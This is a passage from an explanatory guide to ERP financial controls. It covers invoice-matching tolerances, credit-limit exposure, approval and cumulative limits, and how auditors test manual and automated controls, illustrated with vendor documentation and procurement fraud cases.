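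Converting quantities to money also allows larger quantity differences for cheap items than for expensive ones. A $10 limit lets through a bill for 100 missing washers at 10 cents each, but not for one missing $50 bearing. SAP's *Variances in an Invoice Item* describes this as intended. The software treats early invoices similarly, multiplying the value of the line by the number of days between the entry of the invoice and the planned delivery. With a limit of 10,000, a $5,000 invoice could arrive two days early and a $500 invoice twenty days early.

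SAP also checks invoices for goods that a company orders in one unit and pays for in another, such as steel ordered by the sheet and priced by the kilogram. If the invoice shows more kilograms per sheet than the goods receipt, the system reports a variance.

### How much money a tolerance lets through

Companies set tolerances because investigating differences takes time, and very small variances aren't worth much research, according to SAP's course. But small variances can add up to a large loss. If ten thousand $1,000 orders are each overbilled by $9, the company overpays by $90,000. Each difference is only 0.9%, so every invoice passes both limits, and the system doesn't block any of them or show a message.

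The limits cap the loss. SAP accepts a difference equal to the limit, so suppliers could take at most $10 on each of these orders, or $100,000 in total. With only the 10% limit in force, the maximum would be $1 million.

Whether the tolerance is too loose depends on what an investigation costs and who is causing the differences. If clearing one blocked invoice takes $20 of staff time, blocking all ten thousand would cost $200,000 to save $90,000. That calculation is sound for scattered mistakes but less so if one supplier has worked out the limit and overbills by just under it every time, since a single phone call might end the overbilling on thousands of invoices. A company can find such a supplier by adding up the accepted differences by supplier every few months, which is an inexpensive detective control.

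The overpayment is easier to see in the accounts if the company carries the item at a fixed standard price, because SAP then posts the difference to a separate price difference account, where an accountant can see the balance grow. If the company values stock at a moving average of what it paid, SAP adds the overcharge to the value of the stock, as long as enough of the goods are still on hand, and the loss appears as a slightly higher unit cost for the bearings.

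A company can make SAP block any invoice above the order price by setting the upper price limit to zero and switching the check on. In an example from Microsoft's older Dynamics documentation, *About Accounts payable invoice matching*, a company with a 5% price tolerance accepts a unit price of 1.05 and flags 1.10.

### Settings that let a mismatch through

In SAP, a price below the lower tolerance limit triggers only a warning. A customer reported that an invoice well below the order price went through without a payment block, and SAP's *PP Tolerance lower limit exceeded does not set payment block* states that this is standard behaviour because the block exists to prevent overpayment. That is reasonable for the payment, but a bill for bearings at $35 instead of $50 can mean that the supplier sent a different part or that the buyer entered the wrong price in the order. The clerk who could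 investigate sees the warning but can still post the invoice.

The more expensive gap concerns invoices that arrive before any goods. When the warehouse has recorded no delivery, SAP replaces its ordinary quantity tolerance with a separate one, DW. SAP's *Setting Tolerance key DW for Invoice Block*, written for the cloud product, explains that the system won't block such an invoice unless the company selects "Check Limit" for DW. Without that setting, a company with a strict quantity tolerance may still pay $5,300 for 100 bearings that never arrived. If the warehouse had received a single bearing, the ordinary tolerance would have applied and blocked the payment.

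An empty setting can have opposite effects in different systems. In the older version of SAP that companies run on their own servers, the system blocks every invoice without a receipt if the company has no entry for DW. The danger there is an entry set to "Do not check". In Oracle's payables software, a percentage tolerance of zero allows no difference, but a blank field allows an unlimited one, so an administrator who clears the field to make the check strict turns it off.

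SAP offers a firmer rule for individual orders. If the order line requires invoice verification based on goods receipts, the clerk can't enter an invoice until the warehouse has recorded a delivery. SAP recommends this for goods that need a quality inspection, because the system can't hold an invoice for an inspection if the invoice came before the goods.

The check may not run even when it is set up on the settings screen. SAP's *MIRO*, a support note named after the invoice-entry transaction, covers invoices that the system did not check for price although the company had set the price tolerance. Some routes into the system also bypass checks that run on the screen. As with other limits, a trial with a deliberately wrong invoice, entered by the route in question, is better evidence than the settings.

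Other products let the company choose both the limit and what happens when it is exceeded. In the ERP system Sage X3, the company can set each tolerance to either warn or block, according to the help page *Matching tolerances*. A user with the right permission can override a block on an invoice, but nobody can override a block on a receipt, such as one that stops the warehouse from accepting more than the company ordered.

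### Two-way matching, four-way matching and payment without an invoice

Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching* lists the matching rules as the following inequalities, all of which apply within the company's tolerances.

| Method | What must hold | Result for the bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Billed quantity ≤ ordered quantity; invoice price ≤ order price | Finds the $300, misses the $500 |
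| Three-way | Also: billed quantity ≤ received quantity | Finds both |
| Four-way | Also: billed quantity ≤ quantity accepted on inspection | Finds both, and any defective units |

If eight of the 90 bearings failed inspection, a four-way match would allow billing for only 82 and flag the other 18 units, worth $900, as excess. Workday suggests four-way matching for high-value items that need inspection, and two-way matching where there are no goods to receive. Microsoft's documentation also describes a cruder match that compares only the invoice total with the order total. It takes the least staff time, but it can miss an overcharge on one line that is offset by an undercharge on another.

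A company can also match without an invoice. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990, *Harvard Business Review*) describes the best-known example, Ford. In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America. Its clerks did the three-way match by hand, comparing 14 items of data across the order, the receiving document and the invoice, and spent most of their time on cases where the three disagreed. Ford's managers hoped new computer systems would cut the staff by about 20%. Then they found that Mazda did the same work with five people. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its department was five times as large as it should be.

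Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Under the new process, the buyer enters the order in a database. When goods arrive, the receiving clerk looks for an open order and sends the delivery back if there is none. If there is one, the clerk accepts the goods, and the computer matches the part number, unit of measure and supplier code, then prepares the payment. Hammer reports that Ford cut the number of staff by 75% wherever it introduced the process.

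Hammer ran a consulting firm that advised on such redesigns, and he gives no error rates to support the claim that Ford's financial information became more accurate. Ford's staffing figures also reflect a complete change of process, so they don't show what a company saves by automating an ordinary three-way match.

Under payment on receipt, the supplier cannot overprice because the company pays its own order price, but the warehouse count becomes much more important. If the clerk in the bearing example records 100 units instead of 90 and an honest supplier bills for 90, a three-way match pays the right amount because the invoice is lower than the receipt. Under payment on receipt, the company pays $500 too much and has no invoice to compare with the count.

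### Why agreement between three records is evidence

The match only compares figures. It is useful as evidence because different people with different interests create the records. The buyer records the agreed price, the warehouse clerk records what was delivered, and the supplier requests payment. A supplier who bills for missing goods needs the clerk to record them as received, and the clerk normally gains nothing from doing so.

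The same is true of honest mistakes. Suppose a supplier bills for too many units on 2% of invoices and clerks count too many on 2% of deliveries. If the mistakes are independent, both occur on 0.04% of orders, and the match misses the error only if the two numbers are wrong by a similar amount. If the clerk copies the delivery note, as in the pump-seal example, the match misses nearly all of the 2%, because the supplier often prints the note from the same data as the invoice. Two of the three records the software compares then come from the supplier. One remedy is to hide the expected quantity from the clerk, who then has to count.

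The receipt doesn't confirm the price, so the match can only compare the invoice price with the order price. If the buyer agreed to pay a friend's company $80 for a $50 bearing, an $80 invoice will match. Someone has to question the price when the buyer places the order.

If one person or software agent creates all three records, their agreement shows only that the entries are consistent. *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a public purchase log from a multinational paint and coatings maker based in the Netherlands, gives an idea of how often the roles overlap. It covers 251,734 order items from some 60 subsidiaries. In *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019) found 3,384 completed items in the log for which the same person created the order and recorded at least one receipt. These were 1.7% of completed items but 8.6% of their value. The publishers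 rescaled the amounts to protect the company, so the percentage of value is more informative than the €61.4 million that Porter and colleagues report. Nothing in the log shows that any of these purchases was fraudulent.

The match is weakest for services, because nobody can count them on delivery. In the same log, the order, record of work done and goods receipt for the typical service item were all created at the same moment, often by an automated job. Such a receipt adds little evidence, since nobody seems to have checked the work between the order and the invoice. Porter and colleagues also found that 53% of completed service items had at least one amount that differed from the order, compared with 1.1% of all completed items. They suspect users confuse unit prices with totals.

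### Fraud with a genuine, false or missing receipt

The simplest way to defeat the match is to record a false receipt. If a warehouse clerk agrees to record 100 bearings when 90 arrive, the quantity test passes and the supplier can share the extra $500 with the clerk. The match cannot detect this, and only a later stock count might.

Dhirendra Prasad, a buyer at Apple, defrauded the company without needing a false count of goods received. Prasad chose suppliers and placed orders for repair parts, and Apple paid the invoice amounts that Prasad entered into the purchasing system, according to the US Department of Justice's *Notice of Related Case in a Criminal Action* (2022). Prasad therefore controlled two of the three records, the order and the invoice. In about 2016, Prasad had components shipped from an Apple warehouse in Nevada to a complicit supplier, who repackaged them and sent them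 back to Apple's warehouse. Prasad created purchase orders for them, the supplier sent invoices, and Apple bought its own parts. In 2013, another supplier had removed components from Apple's motherboards and sold them back to the company. The IRS's *Former Apple employee admits defrauding Apple of more than $17 million* (2022) describes both schemes as Prasad admitted them in a plea agreement.

Neither document mentions a three-way match, so the court record doesn't establish which checks Apple ran. But in both schemes the order, receipt and invoice would have agreed, because Apple had ordered the goods, received them and been invoiced for them. The suspicious event was the earlier shipment out of Apple's inventory, which a three-way match doesn't cover. Prasad also admitted causing Apple to pay for items and services it never received, though the documents don't show who confirmed those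 deliveries.

The fraud ran from 2011 to 2018 and cost Apple more than $17 million. A judge sentenced Prasad to three years in prison in April 2023. Prosecutors told the court that Prasad had used inside knowledge of Apple's fraud-detection methods to avoid them, according to the IRS's *Former Apple employee sentenced to prison for conspiracy to defraud Apple* (2023).

A fraudster may also be able to avoid the need for a receipt. In May 2025, Intel's Israeli company sued a former employee and a supplier over about 3 million shekels (roughly $840,000 at the time), alleging that the employee got a manager's approval to buy components and then changed the purchase to services. Calcalist's *Intel uncovers multi-million fraud scheme by ex-employee and supplier* reports that Intel does not require a signed delivery note or a colleague's confirmation for services, so the supplier could bill for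 goods that never came. The parties settled on confidential terms in April 2026, and no court tested the allegations, according to Calcalist's *Intel settles multi-million fraud case against ex-employee and supplier*.

If Intel's account is right, the weak point was the purchase type field, which determined whether the company required a receipt and which the employee could change after the manager had approved the order. In SAP, two flags on each order line similarly determine whether the system expects a goods receipt and whether the invoice must wait for it. Anyone who can change those flags can turn a three-way match into a two-way one. In the Dutch company's log, only 1,044 items were on two-way matching, but the typical one was worth about ten times as much as the typical item on the most common form of three-way matching.

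### Who releases a blocked invoice

A block can end in two ways. The records may change until they agree, or a person may decide to pay although they don't.

The software can often lift a block automatically when the records change. If the warehouse receives the ten missing bearings, or the supplier issues a credit note for them, SAP can clear the quantity block. Oracle's payables software does the same, and Oracle's *Using Approval* mentions that it also lifts a hold when someone adjusts the order to match. So a buyer who changes the order price from $50 to $53 removes the price hold without touching the invoice. A company that limits who may release holds but lets buyers edit an order after the invoice has arrived is therefore letting buyers remove price holds too. It can prevent this by requiring approval again for any later price change.

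SAP's *Tolerances* explains that when a person decides, the finance department can pay only after the separate release. The buyer is usually the one who knows whether $53 is right, but may also have made the mistake or know the supplier well. It therefore makes sense for the buyer to explain the difference in writing and for someone in accounts payable who did not enter the invoice to release it. This takes a day or two, and on busy days the second person may accept the explanation without checking it.

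### How many invoices the match blocks

Public figures on blocked invoices are scarce, and the Dutch company's log is one of the few sources that doesn't come from a seller of invoice software. Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019) break down its 251,734 items by matching method in *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*. For 221,010 of them, the three-way match lets the invoice come first but holds payment until the goods arrive. Another 15,182 required the receipt first, and 14,498 were consignment goods, whose invoices the company handles in a separate process.

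The log records the removal of payment blocks far more often than their creation, so blocks have to be counted by their removals. Porter and colleagues studied a large company with an established system, looking at completed items in the large group that allows the invoice to come before the goods. The invoice did come first for about 9% of these items, and the company later removed a block on roughly 95% of those. For the other 91%, the goods came first or at the same time, and the company still removed a block on 21%. Together, these figures imply that about 28% of the items had a block at some point.

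Porter and colleagues regard the removals on goods that had already arrived as unnecessary work. They may be right about many of them, but the dataset doesn't record why each invoice was blocked, and a price above the tolerance would also block an invoice for goods already in the warehouse. Items with a removal took a median of 91 days from order to payment, compared with 72 days for those without. Where the invoice had come first, the median wait between the goods receipt and the removal was nine hours, but the average was four days because a minority of invoices waited much longer.

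Among orders that required a receipt before the invoice, Gutermuth and colleagues found 1,704 sequences in which the company recorded or paid an invoice before it recorded the goods. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which uses the same log to train fraud-detection software, puts 3.8% of all items in its risk class because the amounts did not match or the steps came in the wrong order. These items broke the company's own rules, but it is unknown how many of them cost the company money.

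Porter and colleagues describe a pattern an auditor would want to follow up. For one high-value supplier, the company's staff cancelled invoices more than 120 days after paying them, then recorded and paid new ones within minutes. This may have been a harmless price correction. But SAP's quantity formula no longer counts a cancelled invoice as "already invoiced", so the original goods receipt can support a second payment unless the company has recovered the first.

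## Credit limits and approval limits

A credit limit caps what a customer may owe the company, and an approval limit caps what an employee may spend without approval from someone more senior. Checking an amount against either limit is an easier calculation than the three-way match, which compares three records of one purchase, but the result depends on which amounts the system adds up.

### Adding up what a customer owes

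The pump sale described earlier treated the customer's debt as a single figure, $85,000. An ERP system builds that figure from several parts, because a company that has accepted an order or shipped goods is already at risk, even if it hasn't sent a bill. SAP calls the total the credit exposure, and SAP's *Different Types of Credit Checks* lists its parts:

- **Unpaid invoices:** bills that are in the accounts and that the customer has not paid.
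- **Billing not yet posted:** bills that staff have created but not yet passed to accounting.
- **Open deliveries:** deliveries that the company has not yet billed.
- **Open orders:** goods that the customer has ordered and the company has not yet delivered. The system counts only orders due before a set date, the credit horizon.

Exposure = unpaid invoices + billing not yet posted + open deliveries + open orders due within the horizon

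A customer's credit exposure may not exceed the credit limit. As a sale progresses, its value moves from open orders to deliveries, then to billing and finally to unpaid invoices. Total exposure stays the same until the customer pays, so a clerk cannot make room under the limit by delaying a bill.

Suppose a customer with a $100,000 limit places a new order for $12,000.

| Part of the exposure | Amount |
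|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices | $40,000 |
| Billing not yet posted | $10,000 |
| Open deliveries | $15,000 |
| Open orders due within the horizon | $25,000 |
| Exposure before the new order | $90,000 |
| New order | $12,000 |
| Exposure with the new order | $102,000 |

The total is $2,000 over the limit, so the system blocks the order. An order for $10,000 would have passed. A check that counted only unpaid invoices would have put the total at $40,000 and allowed another $60,000 in orders.

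### The credit horizon

If the $12,000 order is due after the horizon, the system leaves it out of the exposure, which stays at $90,000, and the order passes. With a two-month horizon on 1 March, that would apply to goods due on 15 May.

The horizon exists because some customers order far ahead. A customer that places a year's orders in advance, at $20,000 a month, has $240,000 of open orders on the first day. If it pays within a month of each delivery, it never owes more than about $20,000 for goods it has received. Without a horizon, the company would have to either block a good order or set a limit of $240,000, which would be far too high if the customer stopped paying.

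An order that passes the credit check because it falls beyond the credit horizon needs another check later. SAP's older credit software has a report that rechecks orders as they come within the horizon, and SAP tells companies to run it at the start of each period. If nobody schedules the report, the next check comes at delivery, and only if the company runs credit checks on deliveries.

A customer complained to SAP that the system was not checking orders although the exposure was above the limit. SAP's *Blocked Deliveries not appearing in Manage Documented Credit Decisions App* points to a credit horizon of zero days, which makes the system ignore every open order due after the current date. SAP's *Sales order beyond credit horizon updates Credit Exposure* covers the reverse problem, in which orders due after the horizon still count toward exposure. The horizon applies only to orders, so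 if warehouse staff create the delivery document weeks early, the full value counts from that day.

### When the check runs

A company can run the credit check when a clerk saves the order, when the warehouse creates the delivery, and at goods issue, the entry that records the goods leaving the warehouse. SAP's *Credit Management Blocking Not Working at PGI Level* responds to a company whose system let goods leave even though the buyer was over its credit limit. SAP advises blocking at the order or the delivery, because staff have already picked the goods by the time of goods issue. It suggests giving the clerk a soft warning at the order, blocking the delivery, and showing an error to anyone who tries to ship before a credit controller releases the delivery.

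The best time to check a customer's credit depends on the business, according to Stef Cornelissen, a consultant writing for Mastering SAP. A company that manufactures to order should check when it takes the order, because by delivery it has already spent the money on production. If orders wait in the system for months, checking at delivery makes more sense because the check should reflect the customer's current finances. Blocking an order can also hurt a creditworthy customer, because SAP deletes the delivery dates it had already confirmed.

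Cornelissen would have the system refuse small orders, so that nobody has to review them, and hold large orders for a credit manager. Cornelissen would also exempt major customers from blocks, because delivering late to them can bring heavy claims, and have a senior credit manager watch their accounts instead. The exemption makes commercial sense, but it removes the automated control from the customers whose default would cost the most.

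The check can also stop working without anyone changing a limit. SAP applies its credit checks by risk class, a category in the customer's master record. SAP's *SO Credit Check does not work for customer* describes a company that had set a customer's limit to zero and expected the system to block every order. The orders went through without review because someone had moved the customer to a risk class for which the company had not configured a check. Anyone who can edit the risk class may therefore be able to switch off the check. SAP also does not check a delivery if the risk class was blank when a clerk created the order, even if someone has filled it in since.

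According to Infor's *Credit limits*, a credit limit of zero for a customer group means that the software imposes no limit on the group's members, rather than denying them credit.

A customer with several accounts may have a separate credit limit on each. Microsoft's *Manually set, define, and check customer credit limit patterns* mentions companies that keep several customer accounts for one organisation. If two such accounts each have a $100,000 limit and the system checks them separately, the organisation can owe $200,000.

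### Releasing an order or raising the limit

A credit manager who wants the $12,000 order to go ahead can release it as a single exception or raise the customer's limit, which then applies to every later order until someone lowers it.

When SAP's current cloud product blocks an order for credit, it creates a record called a documented credit decision. The order stays blocked until someone releases that record, even if the limit is raised or the exposure falls to zero. SAP's *Sales Order Remains Credit Blocked After Credit Limit or Credit Segment Change* describes this as standard behaviour. In Oracle's JD Edwards software, a blocked order also waits for an authorised user to release it, even if the customer pays and drops below the limit, according to Oracle's *Understanding Order Releases*.

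This is stricter than the three-way match, where a buyer can remove a price hold by changing the order. It also means that a creditworthy customer may wait days after paying for someone to release the order. SAP's older software has a report that rechecks all blocked orders, and SAP advises running it after the programs that record incoming payments, presumably so that a payment can unblock an order. In such a system, raising the limit might also unblock the order, so the company should control changes to limits as closely as releases.

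Sales staff who earn commission on an order should not have the right to release it. SAP offers an approval workflow in which a business rule picks the approver based on the order's details. The approver can update the credit limit before releasing or rejecting the order. Where one person both changes limits and releases orders, a monthly list of limit increases and the orders that followed is a simple check on that person.

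A release can also cover changes made after the manager approved the order. SAP normally makes no new credit check if a clerk changes or delivers the order on the day of the release, according to SAP's *No new credit check of released documents on the same day*. A company can extend that period and also let a released order grow by a set percentage. Mastering SAP's *Why do previously approved sales orders end up on the credit hold list a second time* gives an example of 15%, which would let the $12,000 order reach $13,800 without another credit check while the release is valid. If the company sets the period or percentage too low, the credit manager has to release the same order again at delivery.

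### Routing a purchase to someone who may approve it

Microsoft's *About signing limits* defines a signing limit as the largest financial commitment that a worker may make on the employer's behalf. The limit works through a workflow, a configured sequence of steps that moves a document from one person to the next.

1. A buyer enters the $20,000 order for pump seals. The buyer's own limit is $10,000.
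2. The system compares the two amounts and sends the order to the buyer's manager.
3. If the manager's limit is also below $20,000, the system can send the order further up, to someone whose limit covers it.
4. That person approves the order, rejects it or returns it for changes. Microsoft's *Purchase requisition workflow* gives the manager the same choices for an internal purchase request.

Steps 2 and 3 are automated. The system applies them to every order the workflow covers, and a buyer cannot bypass them through persuasion. Step 4 is a manual control, like the release of a payment block. The system can ensure that a person with enough authority receives the order, but it cannot determine whether the company needs the seals or whether $50 is a fair price. Auditors therefore have to test the routing and the approver's review separately.

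Recording a limit doesn't necessarily make the system enforce it. *Signing limits for business documents* (2015), a blog post about Microsoft's software, gives the example of an employee with a $10,000 limit. The system raises no error when the employee submits a larger purchase request, because the limit is only a property of the employee until someone builds it into the workflow. An auditor who sees the limit on the employee's record could easily assume that the system enforces it.

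### Splitting an order

The buyer can avoid needing the manager's approval by placing two $10,000 orders for 200 seals each. Each order is within the buyer's limit, so the system approves both. The three-way match will pass them because the supplier delivers and bills for exactly what the buyer ordered.

Splitting gets around the usual approval limit, which applies to each document separately, but not the credit check, which adds the new order to everything else the customer owes. If the customer with $90,000 of exposure splits its $12,000 order in half, the first $6,000 order takes the total to $96,000 and passes. The second takes it to $102,000, and the system blocks it.

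SAP's credit software can also cap the value of a single order, which is useful for a new customer who has no credit limit yet. That cap has the same weakness as an approval limit, because the customer can place five small orders instead of one large one.

A buyer may split an order for reasons other than fraud. The manager may be on holiday while the production line waits for seals, or the two halves may belong to different projects. Either way, the manager loses the chance to object. A person can split an order with little effort, and a software agent could split hundreds.

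### Cumulative limits

The remedy is to add up orders over time, as the credit check does. A cumulative limit might require the manager's approval once a buyer's orders to one supplier exceed $10,000 in any 30 days. The second seal order would then take the total to $20,000, so it would go to the manager.

A purchasing card often combines both kinds of limit. Northern Illinois University's *Commercial Card Request for Exception Form* lists a single-transaction limit and a monthly credit limit, and a cardholder must get permission before exceeding either. The form has signature lines for the cardholder, the approving manager, and the dean or division head. If a card allows $2,500 per transaction and $10,000 a month, a cardholder who has spent $4,000 or less that month can still split a $6,000 purchase into three payments of $2,000. The monthly limit does not detect the split, but it caps the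 month's total at $10,000.

The company has to decide whose orders to add together:

| Total by | What it catches | What gets past it | Who triggers false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and supplier | One buyer splitting an order with one supplier | Two buyers who each place half | Buyers with a regular supplier |
| Supplier only | Several buyers splitting an order between them | A supplier with two master records | Everyone who uses a popular supplier |
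| Person only | One buyer spreading orders across suppliers | Two buyers who each place half | Busy buyers, every month |

If the total resets on the first of each month, a buyer can still avoid the limit by placing half the order on 31 March and half on 1 April. A rolling 30-day total counts both halves together.

Honest repeat orders cause most of the false alarms. A buyer who orders $3,000 of bearings from the same supplier every week passes $10,000 with the fourth order. After that, the system sends every new order to the manager, because the previous 30 days always contain at least three earlier ones. The manager learns to approve these orders without checking them, and may approve the occasional split order the same way.

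If real splits are rare, most alarms will be false, as with the similarity rule for invoices. Raising the limit to $25,000 would remove many false alarms but also let every buyer spend up to $25,000 through small orders.

A narrower rule works better. The company can approve a yearly contract for the bearings once, at its full value, and leave orders under that contract out of the total. It can also add up only orders for the same item within a few days, since split orders usually follow that pattern. A buyer who knows the rule can avoid it by spacing the orders a week apart, but this delays the plant's seals by a week.

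### How many sound customers a credit check holds up

Credit checks have a similar problem with false alarms. Many companies hold new orders from any customer with an overdue invoice. In a survey of 500 organisations reported by NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, 12% of customers were behind on payment at the 25th percentile of companies and 20% at the 75th. At a typical company, this rule would therefore hold orders from many customers who would have paid anyway.

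Some blocks result from limits or records that are out of date. In *AI Credit Blocks Manager app*, Celonis, which sells software for analysing business processes, lists high inflation, seasonal demand and payments applied to the wrong account among the causes. If prices rise by 10%, a customer with $95,000 of exposure that buys the same goods reaches $104,500 without becoming any riskier.

The *ARS.2 E-Textbook*, a training text for accounts receivable specialists, advises companies not to hold orders that the credit department will quickly release, such as an order that takes the customer 1% over the limit or one from a customer with a small or disputed overdue amount. A 5% tolerance would let the $102,000 case through, but the real limit would then be $105,000, and the company should choose that figure deliberately. In Infor's software, a warehouse can have its own tolerance that overrides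 the company's, so a reviewer who checks only the company-wide setting may miss a looser one.

According to Cornelissen, if a company sets its checks too tight, the credit department cannot keep up, and after a while the company loosens the controls or the department starts releasing orders in bulk.

### Whether overrides are justified

Companies rarely publish how often they release held orders, and software makers' documentation describes the procedure without giving rates. A high rate would also be hard to interpret. Some releases happen because the block prompted the customer to pay, which means the control worked, while others waive the limit for a customer who has paid nothing.

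Waiving the limit can also be the right decision. If the $12,000 order costs the company $9,600 to supply, the company earns $2,400 if the customer pays and loses $9,600 if the customer doesn't. Ignoring the cost of chasing late payers, it breaks even at a 20% chance of default. A credit manager who releases 95% of blocked orders may be careless, or may have noticed that very few of these customers have a default risk close to 20%.

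The most relevant evidence is an experiment on credit lines rather than blocked orders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit and get a recommended credit line for each customer from a scoring service. In late 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half of the companies a slider to adjust the recommendation, and followed them until February 2019.

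On average, a customer's balance differed from the recommended credit line by 62%. This is not an override rate, because customers that buy little also show a large difference, and a quarter of the balances showed almost none. The better evidence is that companies with the slider increased their deviations by 18% more than companies without it, and their increases in credit were much larger than their cuts.

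Payments and credit scores later improved more among customers of the companies with the slider than in the control group. But the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the companies with the slider did worse on credit risk but won more sales. Costello sits on the scoring service's advisory board. Three months is also a short time to observe defaults.

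Costello and colleagues argue that the suppliers used private knowledge of their customers. Sutherland (2021) questions this in *Technology is changing lending*, because the extra deviations were concentrated on newer clients, whom suppliers know least. The slider may have just drawn attention to the credit line. If so, some of the changes were not informed judgements, although the average result was still good.

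*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when the decision relied on information that is hard to quantify, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which too much disagreement with the algorithm made loan decisions worse, but overrides helped when reviewers had noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other.

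These findings support letting a credit manager release an order for a specific reason, such as a payment that staff recorded on the wrong account. They give little support to releases that a salesperson requests because a competitor is offering easier terms, unless the company has decided that the extra sales are worth the risk. A company can check its own releases by recording the reason for each one and comparing late payments on released orders with those on orders that passed just under the limit. It cannot check refused orders this way, because they have no payment record.

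## Why auditors test an automated control once and a manual control many times

A credit manager may examine one held order carefully on Monday and release another without reading it on Friday. The software check that held both orders adds up the customer's exposure the same way on both days. Auditors therefore commonly examine about 25 instances, spread over the year, of a review that a person performs every working day. For a check that the software performs, they often test one transaction of each relevant kind.

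The PCAOB does not prescribe how many times an auditor must test either kind of control. Under AS 2201, the evidence an auditor needs depends on the risk that the control is ineffective and that a material weakness would result. That risk depends on, among other things, how often the control operates, how much judgment it requires and whether the people who perform it have changed. An automated control is generally considered lower risk if the IT general controls behind it work, and the PCAOB describes entirely automated controls as "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The amendments of December 15, 2026 do not change these paragraphs.

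Auditors in many other countries follow international standards, including ISA 315, which covers this subject. *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, gives the similar reason that automated controls may be more reliable because people cannot bypass, ignore or override them as easily, and because they are less prone to simple mistakes. This is true of hard blocks, but a clerk can ignore a soft warning with one keystroke, even though the software issues it just as reliably.

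### What 25 clean items prove

Suppose a treasury employee reviews the payment list on each of 250 working days. The auditor picks 25 days at random and finds a proper review on all of them. If the employee skips the review on a fraction p of days, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^25

| True failure rate | Chance that all 25 items are clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
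| 20% | 0.4% |

A control that fails more than 8.8% of the time has less than a 10% chance of producing a sample of 25 with no failures. When auditors find no failures in a sample that size, they can therefore conclude with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9%. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 11%.

A 9% failure rate means 22 missed reviews a year, so 25 clean items are weaker evidence than they may seem. To support a rate below 5% at the same confidence, the auditor needs 45 clean items, and for 1%, 230. Auditors don't test 230 of 250 payment reviews to show that the employee almost never skips one. GAO tells auditors to choose the failure rate they can tolerate before they calculate the sample size.

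If the control fails on one of the 25 items, the 90% limit rises from about 9% to about 15%. The auditor can then test a further sample, and if it has no failures, the first failure may be treated as isolated, depending on how often the control operates, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008). Testing 18 more items without a failure appears to be enough, because one failure in 43 items brings the limit back to about 9%. But because the control gets two chances to pass, one with an 8.8% failure rate would pass about 15% of the time instead of 10%.

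Samples are much smaller for controls that operate less often. GAO suggests testing two instances of a quarterly control, two to four of a monthly one and five to nine of a weekly one. If an accountant skips one of the year's twelve bank reconciliations, a sample of two misses the gap 83% of the time and a sample of four 67% of the time. GAO justifies the small samples by saying that other evidence often carries more weight for these controls. For a control that operates once or twice a year, the auditor may need to test every instance.

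The formula also assumes that the auditor picks items at random, and a random sample can miss failures that cluster. If a colleague who doesn't understand the payment list covers for the treasury employee during a three-week holiday, there is about a one-in-five chance that a sample of 25 days includes none from those weeks. An auditor who knows about the holiday can pick some of those days deliberately. Failures can also cluster by office when ten offices perform one control in their own ways. GAO has the auditor consider whether to divide the population before sampling, because 25 items spread over ten offices give little evidence about any one of them.

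The auditor also has to decide what counts as a clean item. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from least to most evidence: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself. GAO points out that watching is reliable while the auditor is in the room, but it is no evidence about any other day. A signature on the payment list shows only that the employee signed it, so to find out whether the employee would have noticed a wrong payment, the auditor has to check the same list against the same supporting records. The PCAOB also requires the auditor to determine whether the person has the authority and competence to do the job.

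A missed review does not necessarily lead to a wrong payment. If five of the year's 250 lists contain a mistake and the employee skips 9% of reviews at random, a mistake gets through about once every two years. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly, but it does not let auditors conclude that a control worked just because they found no errors in the accounts. This rate does not apply to fraud, because a dishonest colleague can wait for a day when the reviewer is away.

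### One test for each condition

The result of an automated check depends on the transaction, the program, the settings and the stored data that the check reads. If the program, settings and data stay the same, the same invoice gets the same result every time, so entering it 25 times shows no more than entering it once. GAO allows an auditor to observe an application control just once or a few times.

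Testing an automated control once means testing it once for each distinct condition. In *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, the consultants Toshkoff and Sacramone describe testing SAP's three-way match this way. They first record the tolerances in the system's settings. Then, acting as an ordinary user, they enter one transaction that should pass and one that should exceed the tolerance.

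The most important transaction to test is one that the control should block. Tracing a correct invoice through the system doesn't show an auditor that the invoice match works, because the invoice would go through even if the match were switched off.

Two transactions are still too few to test the match described earlier, which has a price limit of $10 and a quantity limit of 10%. Each row below uses a new order for 100 bearings at $50, with 90 already received unless the row lists a different number.

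| Test invoice | Difference | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bearings at $50.50 | $5, or 1% | No block |
| 50 bearings at $51 | $50, or 2% | Block, over the dollar limit |
| 1 bearing at $56 | $6, or 12% | Block, over the percentage limit |
| 100 bearings at $50 | 10 more than received | Block |
| 10 bearings at $50, nothing received | No delivery | Block, if the company has set a limit for this case |
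| 10 bearings at $35 | 30% below the order price | Warning only |

If the company has four subsidiaries with their own tolerances, and invoices can enter the system by three routes, these six conditions become 72. Auditors can shorten the work by reading the settings for all four subsidiaries and entering test invoices only where the settings differ. This is reliable only if they know every setting that matters. An auditor who does not know about the separate limit for undelivered goods will leave out the fifth row, and repeating the tests in the other rows will not reveal the gap.

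*Benchmarking IT application controls*, a 2008 guide for SAP users by de Bruijn and op het Veld, compares several other ways of testing an automated control and their weaknesses. Reading the settings is quick, but it is often hard to be sure that nothing else affects how the control works. Trying to break the control in a test system is more convincing, provided that the test system matches the live one. Analysing the program code takes a very long time. An auditor can also run audit software over all the year's transactions to check whether the system processed each one as expected. For the three-way match, that means recalculating every invoice and listing any that the system should have blocked but didn't.

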